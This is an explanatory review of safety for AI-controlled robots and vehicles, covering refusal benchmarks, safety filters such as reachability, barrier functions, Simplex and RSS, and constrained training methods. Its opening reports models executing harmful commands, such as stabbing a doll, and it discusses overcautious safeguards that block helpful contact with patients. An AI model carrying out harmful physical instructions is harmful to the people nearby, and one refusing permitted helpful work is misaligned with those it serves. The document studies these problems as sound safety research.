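When told to stab the object that was not bread, which was a baby doll, GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 20 trials. This is easier to defend than the case of the can on the stove, because one could argue that stabbing a doll hurts nobody and that a robot that refuses to touch a doll would not be very useful. MolmoAct2 completed only 6% of the harmful tasks, but it refused none of them, so its low score is better explained by lack of skill. Counting only completed harm would have made it look like the safest of the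 three models.

A broader benchmark suggests that the problem extends beyond a few provocative commands. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six recent general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The models generally had high harm rates on these tasks, which included refusing dangerous requests, repairing unsafe plans and responding to hazards that appear while the robot is working.

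It is less clear whether training on robot data removes a model's existing refusals. A direct test would give the same model the same commands before and after that training, with a way to decline both times. RoboHarm compares different models. HazardArena compares early and late stages of robot training, but the early versions could complete hardly any tasks, so their low harm rates are not evidence of refusal. Robot training may have removed the models' refusals, or those refusals may never have affected the part that controls movement.

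Developers can, however, teach refusal as a movement. Chen and colleagues mixed the safe demonstrations with an equal number of automatically generated examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the work area and returns to a safe position. After this training, the real arm completed dangerous tasks in 0.4% of trials (two of 500), down from 39.6%, while its completion rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

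The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, so the result does not show that the robot would refuse an unfamiliar kind of danger. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where safe and dangerous instructions were easy to confuse, such as instructions to hand different objects to a baby. Even for the tested commands, two completions in 500 trials are consistent with a true completion rate of up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

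Driving models can also learn to reject instructions. SimLingo is trained on a task called Action Dreaming, which pairs instructions with driving actions and includes instructions the model should reject. *SimLingo* reports then-leading results on Bench2Drive using only cameras, so this training is compatible with good ordinary driving.

More refusals are not always better. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) found that safeguards on models that generate forceful movements reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. For example, a care robot that refuses to touch anyone can't hurt a patient by gripping too hard, but it also can't help the patient out of a chair.

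### Why refusing is not a fallback

A chatbot can refuse a request without changing the physical world, but a robot has no equivalent option because its motors still do something when the model outputs nothing. Depending on the design, they may repeat the last command, hold their position, brake or lose power.

A car at 30 m/s that stops issuing commands covers about 30 metres in the next second. Suppose the road bends with a radius of 500 metres and the steering returns to straight ahead. The car's sideways error is then roughly

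error ≈ distance² / (2 · radius)

This gives 0.9 metres after one second and 3.6 metres after two, about the width of a lane.

Braking hard is not always safe either. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 56 metres and almost four seconds to stop, and something has to steer it throughout. A car following 30 metres behind at the same speed would hit it if the second driver took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard, because the second car would travel 45 metres before it started to slow down.

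The fallback therefore has to be an action chosen for the present state. Suppose a passenger asks the car to overtake a truck. Before the car pulls out, it can refuse safely by staying behind the truck. If it is already alongside the truck when another vehicle approaches, it may need to brake and drop back or finish overtaking. The right choice depends on the speeds and distances, and a reply such as "I can't do that" doesn't specify how to brake or steer.

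Robot arms can have the same problem. If a gripper is already squeezing someone's finger, it keeps squeezing when the arm holds still. A humanoid robot that loses motor power may fall on the person it was supposed to avoid. Even to stop for a nearby person, ER 2 has to act by calling a safety function. HazardArena's refusals work because the arm holds still or returns to its home position before harm is imminent, and the same response could be useless or harmful a second later.

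In some settings, though, stopping is enough to keep a robot safe. Suppose an arm is bolted to the floor of an empty, fenced cell and moves at 0.25 m/s. If it can decelerate at 2.5 m/s², it stops in a tenth of a second, after travelling just over 1 cm. If its brakes then hold the joints, its gripper holds the object without power, and nothing in the cell can spill or burn, stopping is safe from any position the arm can reach. An engineer can therefore show that a refusal that triggers the brakes is a sound fallback without knowing anything about the model. If the arm starts carrying boiling water, or people can enter the cell while it moves, the engineer has to repeat the analysis.

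## What do classical control methods guarantee, and under what assumptions?

Control engineers have extended the kind of argument that works for a fenced robot arm to cars, aircraft and robots that cannot always stop. They write equations for how the machine moves, state what counts as a failure, and prove that a controller avoids it. Such a proof supports a claim of strength 4, that the system does not fail in any case the equations cover.

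A crash can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop in time if it is 10 metres from a wall. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever.

A safety filter is a run-time component that keeps a machine inside a safe set, whatever policy controls it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide it into three parts. The fallback policy aims only to avoid failure. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the main policy's proposed action. The intervention scheme allows the action if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's action.

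The filter keeps the system safe by allowing an action only if the fallback would still succeed afterwards, so a working fallback is available at every later step. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that this holds for any main policy and any fallback, provided that the system starts in a state that passes the check and the monitor's predictions are correct. A poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often but does not make it unsafe. The main policy could be a VLA model trained in any way, because the proof does not depend on any facts about it. The difficulty is determining which states are safe.

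### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set directly. The engineer first chooses a safety margin, a number that is negative when the system has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over time of the safety margin )

V is the smallest margin during the best possible run from s. The safe set consists of all states where V is at least 0.

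For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the best policy is to brake immediately and as hard as possible. If the car is d metres from the obstacle, moves at speed v and can decelerate at up to b, it stops after v²/(2b) metres, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it starts 50 metres away, V is 16.7 and it stops before the obstacle, but if it starts 30 metres away, V is −3.3 and it hits the obstacle even under full braking.

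*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that this safe set is the largest possible, because it contains every other set of non-failing states in which a controller could keep the system. A filter that uses the exact V therefore never has to intervene earlier than necessary.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats disturbances such as wind, slippery floors and other drivers as an opponent in a game. The controller picks actions to keep the safety margin large, and the opponent picks disturbances to make it small. In the paper's aircraft example, the opponent is a second aircraft, and failure means coming within five miles of it. The method assumes the opponent can react instantly to whatever the controller does. Real wind can't do this, but the assumption makes the result hold in the worst case.

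In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(s) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of min{ margin(s), V(next state) }

A program can solve this on a grid of states by setting V equal to the margin everywhere and then applying the formula repeatedly. Each pass accounts for dangers one step further ahead, so a hundred passes cover a hundred steps. The solution also supplies the fallback, the action that achieves the maximum in each state. From any state in the safe set, this fallback avoids failure under every disturbance within the assumed limits. A gust stronger than the limit can still cause a crash, and a calculation that covers ten seconds gives a guarantee only for those ten seconds.

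The main obstacle is the size of the grid. The braking car has two dimensions, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points. A car that steers in a plane at constant speed has three dimensions and needs a million points. A drone model with ten dimensions would need 10²⁰ points, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 400 million terabytes. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions (an angle and a speed for each joint), and modeling objects or people around it adds more.

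Researchers have found partial ways around this. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits some systems into smaller, linked ones and still gets the exact answer, including for a ten-dimensional quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). Other methods shrink the problem by treating some variables as disturbances, but they can label safe states as unsafe. A third approach, DeepReach, trains a neural network to approximate V. The network may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) adds a way to recover assurances afterwards. Bajcsy and Fisac group this approach with statistical methods that give high confidence, so its result is a claim of strength 3.

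Even a crude model can be useful if the filter checks the model against new observations. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that learned by reinforcement learning under a reachability filter, whose safety analysis treated the whole aircraft as a single point. The filter also intervened when new observations reduced confidence in that analysis. The quadrotor did not crash, and it retreated when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance.

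### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The engineer proposes a function h that is non-negative on a set of safe states, and then shows that in every state some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times h. At the edge of the set h is 0, so the condition forbids it from falling further. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a condition at the edge is enough to keep a system inside the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that the advantage of a condition that applies everywhere is that it lets h fall quickly when the system is far from danger and forces it to fall more slowly near the edge. If α(h) = γh, then h can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

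Ames and colleagues turn this into a filter by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ( action − proposed action )², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it. For many machines, finding that change is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, note that controllers of this general type have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

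For the braking car, the function h = distance − v²/(2b) is a suitable choice. It is the same as V in this simple case, and *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods more generally. If a is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

a ≤ b · (γh/v − 1)

Suppose v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second. At 53.3 metres from the obstacle, h is 20 and the limit on a is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 43.3 metres, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more. At 33.3 metres, h is 0 and the car must brake at the full 6 m/s². While h is non-negative, the required braking never exceeds 6 m/s², so the filter always has a solution.

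Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 66.7 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the obstacle, the old formula still gives h = 6.7, which counts as safe, but even if the car brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The proof is correct, but it assumes b = 6, so its guarantee doesn't hold on the wet road. The engineer could assume b = 3 on every road, but this doubles the required distance in dry weather. The car could also estimate the grip as it drives, but then its safety depends on the estimate.

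Barrier functions tolerate some errors. Ames, Coogan and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the set, the same condition drives it back in. This works only if the machine can apply the control that the condition requires. In the car example, a car outside the set would have to brake harder than b to satisfy the condition, which it cannot do.

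Finding a good h is usually harder than using it. For adaptive cruise control, Ames, Xu and colleagues began with the rule of thumb that a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, which gives h = distance − 1.8v. They put no limit on braking at first, and in simulation the controller exceeded typical comfort limits. The problem is worse with a stationary obstacle. At 20 m/s and 36 metres away, h is 0, and keeping it from falling requires braking at 11.1 m/s². Braking at 5.6 m/s² would stop the car in time, but the condition on h requires more than the braking limit of b = 6 m/s² allows, so the quadratic program has no solution.

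Ames, Xu and colleagues then built functions that include the braking limit. They used the same idea to keep a car within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane, with sideways speed and acceleration in place of v and b. They noted that designing such functions under control limits remained an open problem for a broader class of systems. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that find such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear equations.

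A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how these filters can create unwanted resting points, endless loops and unbounded paths. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, its policy may push straight ahead while the filter cancels the forward motion, so the robot stands still.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, guarantee safety for industrial systems when disturbances stay within known bounds. Their learned approximation runs faster, but the guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

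### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a software architecture that lets a machine use an unverified controller. This high-performance controller normally runs the machine, but a verified decision module switches to a second controller when necessary. The second controller is also verified, which is possible because it is simple. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

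Designers have used the arrangement in avionics, pacemakers and remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The high-performance controller can also be learned. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

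The decision module needs to know which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe from then on. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and to switch to the simple controller as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

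For the braking car on a dry road, the simple controller could apply the brakes. Suppose the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. In that time the car could travel 2 metres and gain 0.2 m/s, so the module has to switch at 36.0 metres instead of 33.3. With a check every half second, it has to switch at 47.0 metres. The module can check the car's position and speed many times while a VLA model is still computing, so it does not need to wait for a slow policy.

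A Simplex guarantee depends only on the simple controller, the decision module and the model of the car, so the proof still holds if engineers replace the high-performance controller. This makes Simplex a good match for learned policies, which developers retrain often. A statistical claim about a self-driving car may need millions of new miles after each change to its policy.

The guarantee covers only the states from which analysis shows that the simple fallback controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe these states limits the switching rule. If the fallback can only brake in a straight line, the rule must treat a state as unrecoverable when braking would not prevent a crash, even if a small swerve would. A more capable fallback would take over less often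 but would be harder to verify.

Simplex's safety proof also depends on the simple controller and the decision module running correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one can make the machine unsafe. One remedy, described in *S3A*, is to put both on a separate chip from the untrusted controller.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

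Other drivers are the hardest part of the world to model. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars around it all steer into it, so no controller can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), has the more modest aim of ensuring that a self-driving car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, because they considered statistical testing impractical. They estimated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

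RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_min or more. The front car brakes at no more than b_max.

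Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

*ScenePilot* (2026) attributes long RSS distances mainly to the response time and the cautious braking figures. In this example, the response time accounts for 15.4 metres and the difference in braking for the other 25. If the rear car could react instantly and brake as hard as the front car, the required distance would be zero.

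When the gap falls below d, the car must make a "proper response". During the response time it may accelerate only within the limit, and it must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The gap must fall below d before the car can hit the one in front, and at that moment there is just enough room for the proper response. The car therefore either gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap falls below d.

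### Are the assumptions about other drivers realistic?

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to tell from the rear car how hard the front car can brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a distance of 45.4 metres. With the 40.4 metres from the formula, it could hit the front car at about 6 m/s. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this problem but raise the distance to 65.4 metres, the same as if the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

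Some researchers base those values on custom. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets b_min at 6 m/s² for German motorways so that the distance roughly matches a rule taught to drivers there, which is to keep a gap in metres of half the speedometer reading. This is a sensible way to choose a number that other drivers will accept, but it isn't evidence that a particular car can brake at 6 m/s² on a particular day.

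*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), written with funding from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, examines the assumptions in detail and lists many ways they can fail. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or tyres, or may hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes allow. The car behind may have hot or worn brakes, or may be on ice while the front car's tyres are on a cleared strip. Tyres also have less grip left for braking in a curve, because they are using some of it to turn.

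They calculated the RSS distance with both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second. Here are some of their results, with braking in units of g (9.8 m/s²):

| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Rear car brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674 m | 79 m | 19 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| Over 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

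No single distance works for all these cases. Always keeping 727 metres back would be safe but useless, and keeping 41 metres back would give no guarantee on ice. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately for each. The only probability left to estimate is that the car has picked the right category. This seems a good way to organise the problem, but the car's overall safety still depends on how often it mistakes ice for a wet road.

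They also found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 4. The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car closes in by 0.75 metres during its half-second response and by another 1.1 metres before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs at least 1.9 metres. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but an engineer who enters measured values for a car with good brakes could get an unsafe distance.

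The most important assumption is about how other people behave. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that the RSS proof for one car relies on the others acting responsibly. If everyone follows the rules, nobody crashes. If a driver cuts in a few metres ahead and brakes, a car that obeys RSS may still crash. The other driver is to blame under the rules, which helps decide liability but doesn't protect the passengers.

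A self-driving car has to make some assumptions about how other road users will behave. Koopman and colleagues note that if a car treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would stop. RSS has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so critics can dispute a number like 8 m/s² and change it. A driving policy trained on human recordings also depends on how other drivers behave, but nobody can inspect the policy to find out which behaviour it relies on.

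### How does this compare with feedback training?

Proofs in control theory apply to a small model that an engineer has fully specified. Feedback training can handle tasks that nobody knows how to specify, such as driving through a flock of birds, but by itself it provides no proof of what the policy will do. Bajcsy and Fisac say that control methods offer rigorous certificates but rely on hand-made descriptions of the world and rigid models of people. They add that AI models have much richer representations, but the field lacks a mature way to analyse how a system's actions and people's reactions affect each other over time.

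Classical control methods separate what people value from what they need, whereas RLHF puts both into one reward. Values belong in the objective the system maximises, where it can trade one against another, while needs, such as not being injured, belong in constraints that must always hold.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose combining the traditions by running the reachability game on an AI model's own internal representation of the situation. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with cooking, and the chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave. The child might then choose a metal bowl, so a filter that predicted possible outcomes would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Engineers would not have to write a rule about metal, because the model's representation already encodes the danger of microwaving it.

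The theorem guarantees that the system never enters a state that the AI model classifies as a failure, as long as people's actions stay within the range the model predicts. It therefore gives no protection against harms that the model does not classify as failures. For instance, if a filter relied on the model that missed HazardArena's property hazards, a robot could throw away someone's wallet without violating the guarantee.

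The parts of such a filter would also be learned, and therefore approximate. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, as a result, developers will be able to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. These are weaker than what the two researchers call "if–then" certificates, under which a failure can happen only if a stated assumption is false.

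## Can safety limits be trained into the model?

Constrained training is meant to give a learned model the separation that classical control has between what is preferred and what is required. The model learns to maximise a reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The limit is applied only during training, and the finished model can run without anything checking its actions.

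### A limit instead of a price

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes the states, actions, physics and reward, and adds one or more costs, such as one point per collision. Training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · reward ], subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · cost ] ≤ limit

Here t is the step number within an episode, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If there are several costs, each has its own limit.

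Chatbot developers use the same idea. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard constrained form of RLHF, which maximises a learned score for helpfulness while keeping the average of a learned score for harm below a threshold. The threshold is only useful if the harm score has a meaningful zero, and comparisons alone cannot provide one. A robot simulator can avoid this problem by counting violations directly.

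Many methods turn the limit into a price, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[reward] − λ · ( E[cost] − limit )

After each batch of practice runs, the training program updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + step size × (measured cost − limit) )

The penalty λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. The engineer chooses an acceptable crash rate and doesn't have to decide how many points a crash should lose. In the earlier example of a car that earns points by driving faster, the right choice depended on whether a crash lost more than 100 points. With a constraint, if driving faster breaks the crash limit, λ rises until it passes 100 and the policy slows down. λ then starts to fall again, so it can oscillate.

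### What a limit on an average permits

Constrained training aims at strength 2, which limits the average number of violations, so a policy can meet the limit and still have rare but severe episodes. For example, a limit of 0.01 violations per episode allows a policy that commits 100 violations in one episode out of 10,000 and none in the others. A developer who tested this policy on 200 episodes would have a 98% chance of seeing no violations.

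Discounting can hide violations too. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. A training program can avoid this by comparing the undiscounted sum of costs with the limit.

### Fewer violations in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to a VLA model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. The robot practised in simulated homes, drawn from a set of 150,000 computer-generated scenes. Zhang and colleagues defined five types of hazard:

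- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

A violation carries a one-point penalty, but some types count again at every step. A robot that spends ten steps bumping into a corner can therefore receive ten times the penalty of one that knocks a knife off a table.

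Zhang and colleagues mainly compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone. They set SafeVLA's cost limit at 20% of the level where FLaRe's cost settled during training. They also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts a safety penalty from the reward. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
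|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.36 | 75.0%, cost 4.76 | 86.5%, cost 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.08 | 91.8%, cost 7.50 | 92.8%, cost 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.36 | 45.0%, cost 18.19 | 63.7%, cost 8.08 |

SafeVLA cut total safety violations across the three tasks by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. Its success rate was also slightly higher on every task, so the reduction didn't come from making the robot do less. In a separate test, the adjustable penalty gave a higher success rate than any of the fixed penalties that met the same limit.

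For navigation, the limit was about 2.32 points per episode, so the average of 1.85 supports a claim of strength 2. The result for fetching is less clear because one of the paper's tables gives a cost of 8.084 and another gives 8.984. If the limit were 20% of FLaRe's cost in the table above, or 8.67, only the lower figure would meet it. Either way, a robot that commits about eight violations each time it fetches something is not ready for a real home.

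Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots tasks that were almost impossible. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68 as it kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.20. This matters because a robot in a home will sometimes receive a request it can't carry out, and it should fail without breaking anything.

The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When the researchers used the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the navigation cost was 5.01, slightly worse than the cost for FLaRe with a penalty. A robot can learn to avoid a hazard from a constraint only if the hazard occurs in training and the cost function detects it.

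### Does the limit hold when the scene changes?

The researchers then changed how the homes looked. In navigation, every change raised the average cost from 1.85 to above the limit of 2.32: 3.10 with new colours, 2.49 with new lighting, 2.98 with new materials and 3.21 with all three. In fetching, new colours raised the cost from 8.98 to 15.34, but new lighting and new materials each lowered it slightly.

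Even under these changes, SafeVLA's costs were far below FLaRe's in ordinary conditions, so the claim that it behaves better (strength 1) still holds. But SafeVLA no longer stayed below the limit in navigation when colours changed. The penalty weight λ is used only during training, and afterwards nothing measures the cost or corrects the policy when the cost rises.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the picking task on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They used separate models to estimate the positions of objects and gave the robot those estimates instead of raw camera images. This reduces the effect of unfamiliar colours and lighting but makes the robot's safety depend on the estimates.

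### Choosing between reward and recovery

A single safety penalty applies everywhere, even in an empty room where the robot could safely move faster. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead trains the policy either to do its task or to get out of danger, depending on the state.

The policy's training objective depends on a critic, a network that estimates the reachability value from the previous section, which is the smallest safety margin during the best possible run. If the critic's estimate for the policy's action is above a threshold, the policy trains only for task reward. Otherwise, it trains only to raise the estimate. The finished policy runs without the critic.

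Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. They counted an episode as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car, seen from above | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Home navigation | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
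| Home fetching | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every environment. Tayal and Nambi report an average fall in cost of 57%, but this figure is correct only if the cost for the simple car is zero, as they write in one passage. Their tables give 1.30, which makes the average fall about 47%. Even with ShieldVLA, only 32% to 68% of episodes were both safe and successful.

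SafeVLA also scores lower under the stricter definition of success. It found the object in 86.5% of its developers' navigation tests, but found it without a violation in only 59% of Tayal and Nambi's tests. The two groups ran separate tests, but the gap suggests that many of SafeVLA's successes include at least one violation.

Tayal and Nambi tested how much the switching helps the wheeled robot by using the same critic to set an ordinary penalty instead. The cost was 7.80, compared with 6.90 for ShieldVLA and 14.6 for SafeVLA, so most of the fall in cost didn't require the switch. The switch mainly raised the rate at which the robot finished its task safely, from 33% to 54%.

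ShieldVLA also performed better than SafeVLA when colours and lighting changed. With both changed, its cost in home navigation fell to 0.77, while SafeVLA's rose to 3.27. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic's estimates become more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steer the policy towards recovery. But the policy runs without the critic, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the cause remains unclear.

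### Why the reachability guarantee does not carry over

ShieldVLA borrows the idea of reachability analysis, but its claims are only of strength 1, as Tayal and Nambi acknowledge when they call all of them empirical. The critic learns by repeatedly applying

Q = (1 − γ) · margin + γ · min{ margin, average over next states of the best Q available there }

Q is the estimated safety value of an action, and the margin is negative when the robot has failed. Tayal and Nambi prove that repeated updates converge to a single answer if the program updates a separate value for every state and action. A neural network instead has to generalise from a limited number of runs, so, like DeepReach, it can mistake an unsafe state for a safe one. It also learns little about dangerous states that the policy rarely visits.

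Even an exact solution to this formula would not provide the classical guarantee, because the formula averages over what might happen next, while classical reachability assumes the worst possible disturbance. If an action leads to a state worth +1 with 99% probability and to a crash worth −1 with 1% probability, the average is +0.98, and the action counts as safe.

The discount γ causes another error. Suppose the margin is 1 now, but every action leads to a permanent failure with a margin of −0.01. With γ at 0.99, the value is 0.01 − 0.0099, or 0.0001, so the state counts as safe although failure is one step away. A threshold above zero catches this case, but engineers have to choose the threshold by experiment.

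A perfect critic wouldn't be enough either, because it only affects training. The policy may not fully learn to avoid dangerous actions, and nothing replaces those actions with safe ones after training ends.

### Can a model warn the robot in time?

All these methods need something to detect danger during training. A simulator can report a collision when it happens, but the robot would learn more from a warning a second earlier. Vision-language models might provide one because they can judge how dangerous a scene looks before anything has gone wrong.

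For the wheeled robot, ShieldVLA used a vision-language model with eight billion parameters to score each frame on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. It calibrated the scores with one label per episode, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. Replacing these scores with a simple collision signal lowered the robot's penalty for unsafe behaviour from 6.90 to 2.80, but also lowered its rate of safe success from 54% to 31%. Tayal and Nambi think the robot became too cautious because the collision signal didn't show how near the danger was.

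The scores still gave only a weak warning. On a set of difficult frames from before contact, the best version ranked a randomly chosen unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether collisions can be predicted using scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. They added the scores to constrained training for simulated driving, with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". On a racetrack, none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and on average they were lower than at other times.

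The training method would have wasted even a good danger score, because it averaged the score over all episodes in a batch before adjusting λ, which erased the information about when the danger occurred. In practice, the score changed λ by less than 0.0004.

A second CLIP score gave the policy a bonus for images that matched descriptions of good driving. Tetteh and Fleming set a limit of 25 cost points per episode and counted how often an episode cost more than 100:

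| Driving setting | Constrained training | With CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The CLIP scores helped in the hard setting, hurt in the easy one and made no clear difference in between. Part of the improvement in the hard setting may come from cars that hardly moved, since 28.6% of episodes with the scores had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without them. These results support at most a claim of strength 1 for the hard setting.

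The table also shows that training with a limit does not ensure that the policy meets it. If 31.6% of episodes incurred more than 100 points, the average over all episodes must be more than 31.6, which is above the limit of 25, even if the other episodes incurred none. By the same calculation, both methods broke the limit in the medium setting, and the CLIP version also broke it in the easy one.

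### Practising in an imagined world

A robot can practise dangerous movements without hurting anyone if a world model predicts their results. In *SafeDojo* (2026), the world model is a video generator that shows what the robot's camera would probably see after each chunk of eight commands. One network uses these generated frames to assess whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step. GRPO then trains the policy, using a Lagrange multiplier to balance task success against the risk of contact.

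The robot can do this practice without colliding with anything, but the world model and the contact predictor need examples of collisions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 recorded simulator runs, half of which included a collision.

On the obstacle layouts used for training, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. On new layouts, the advantage of imagined practice largely disappeared, with SafeDojo at 49.62% and SafeVLA at 49.50%. In tests on a real robot, SafeDojo completed 70% of tasks safely, the best result in the comparison, though the number of trials was small.

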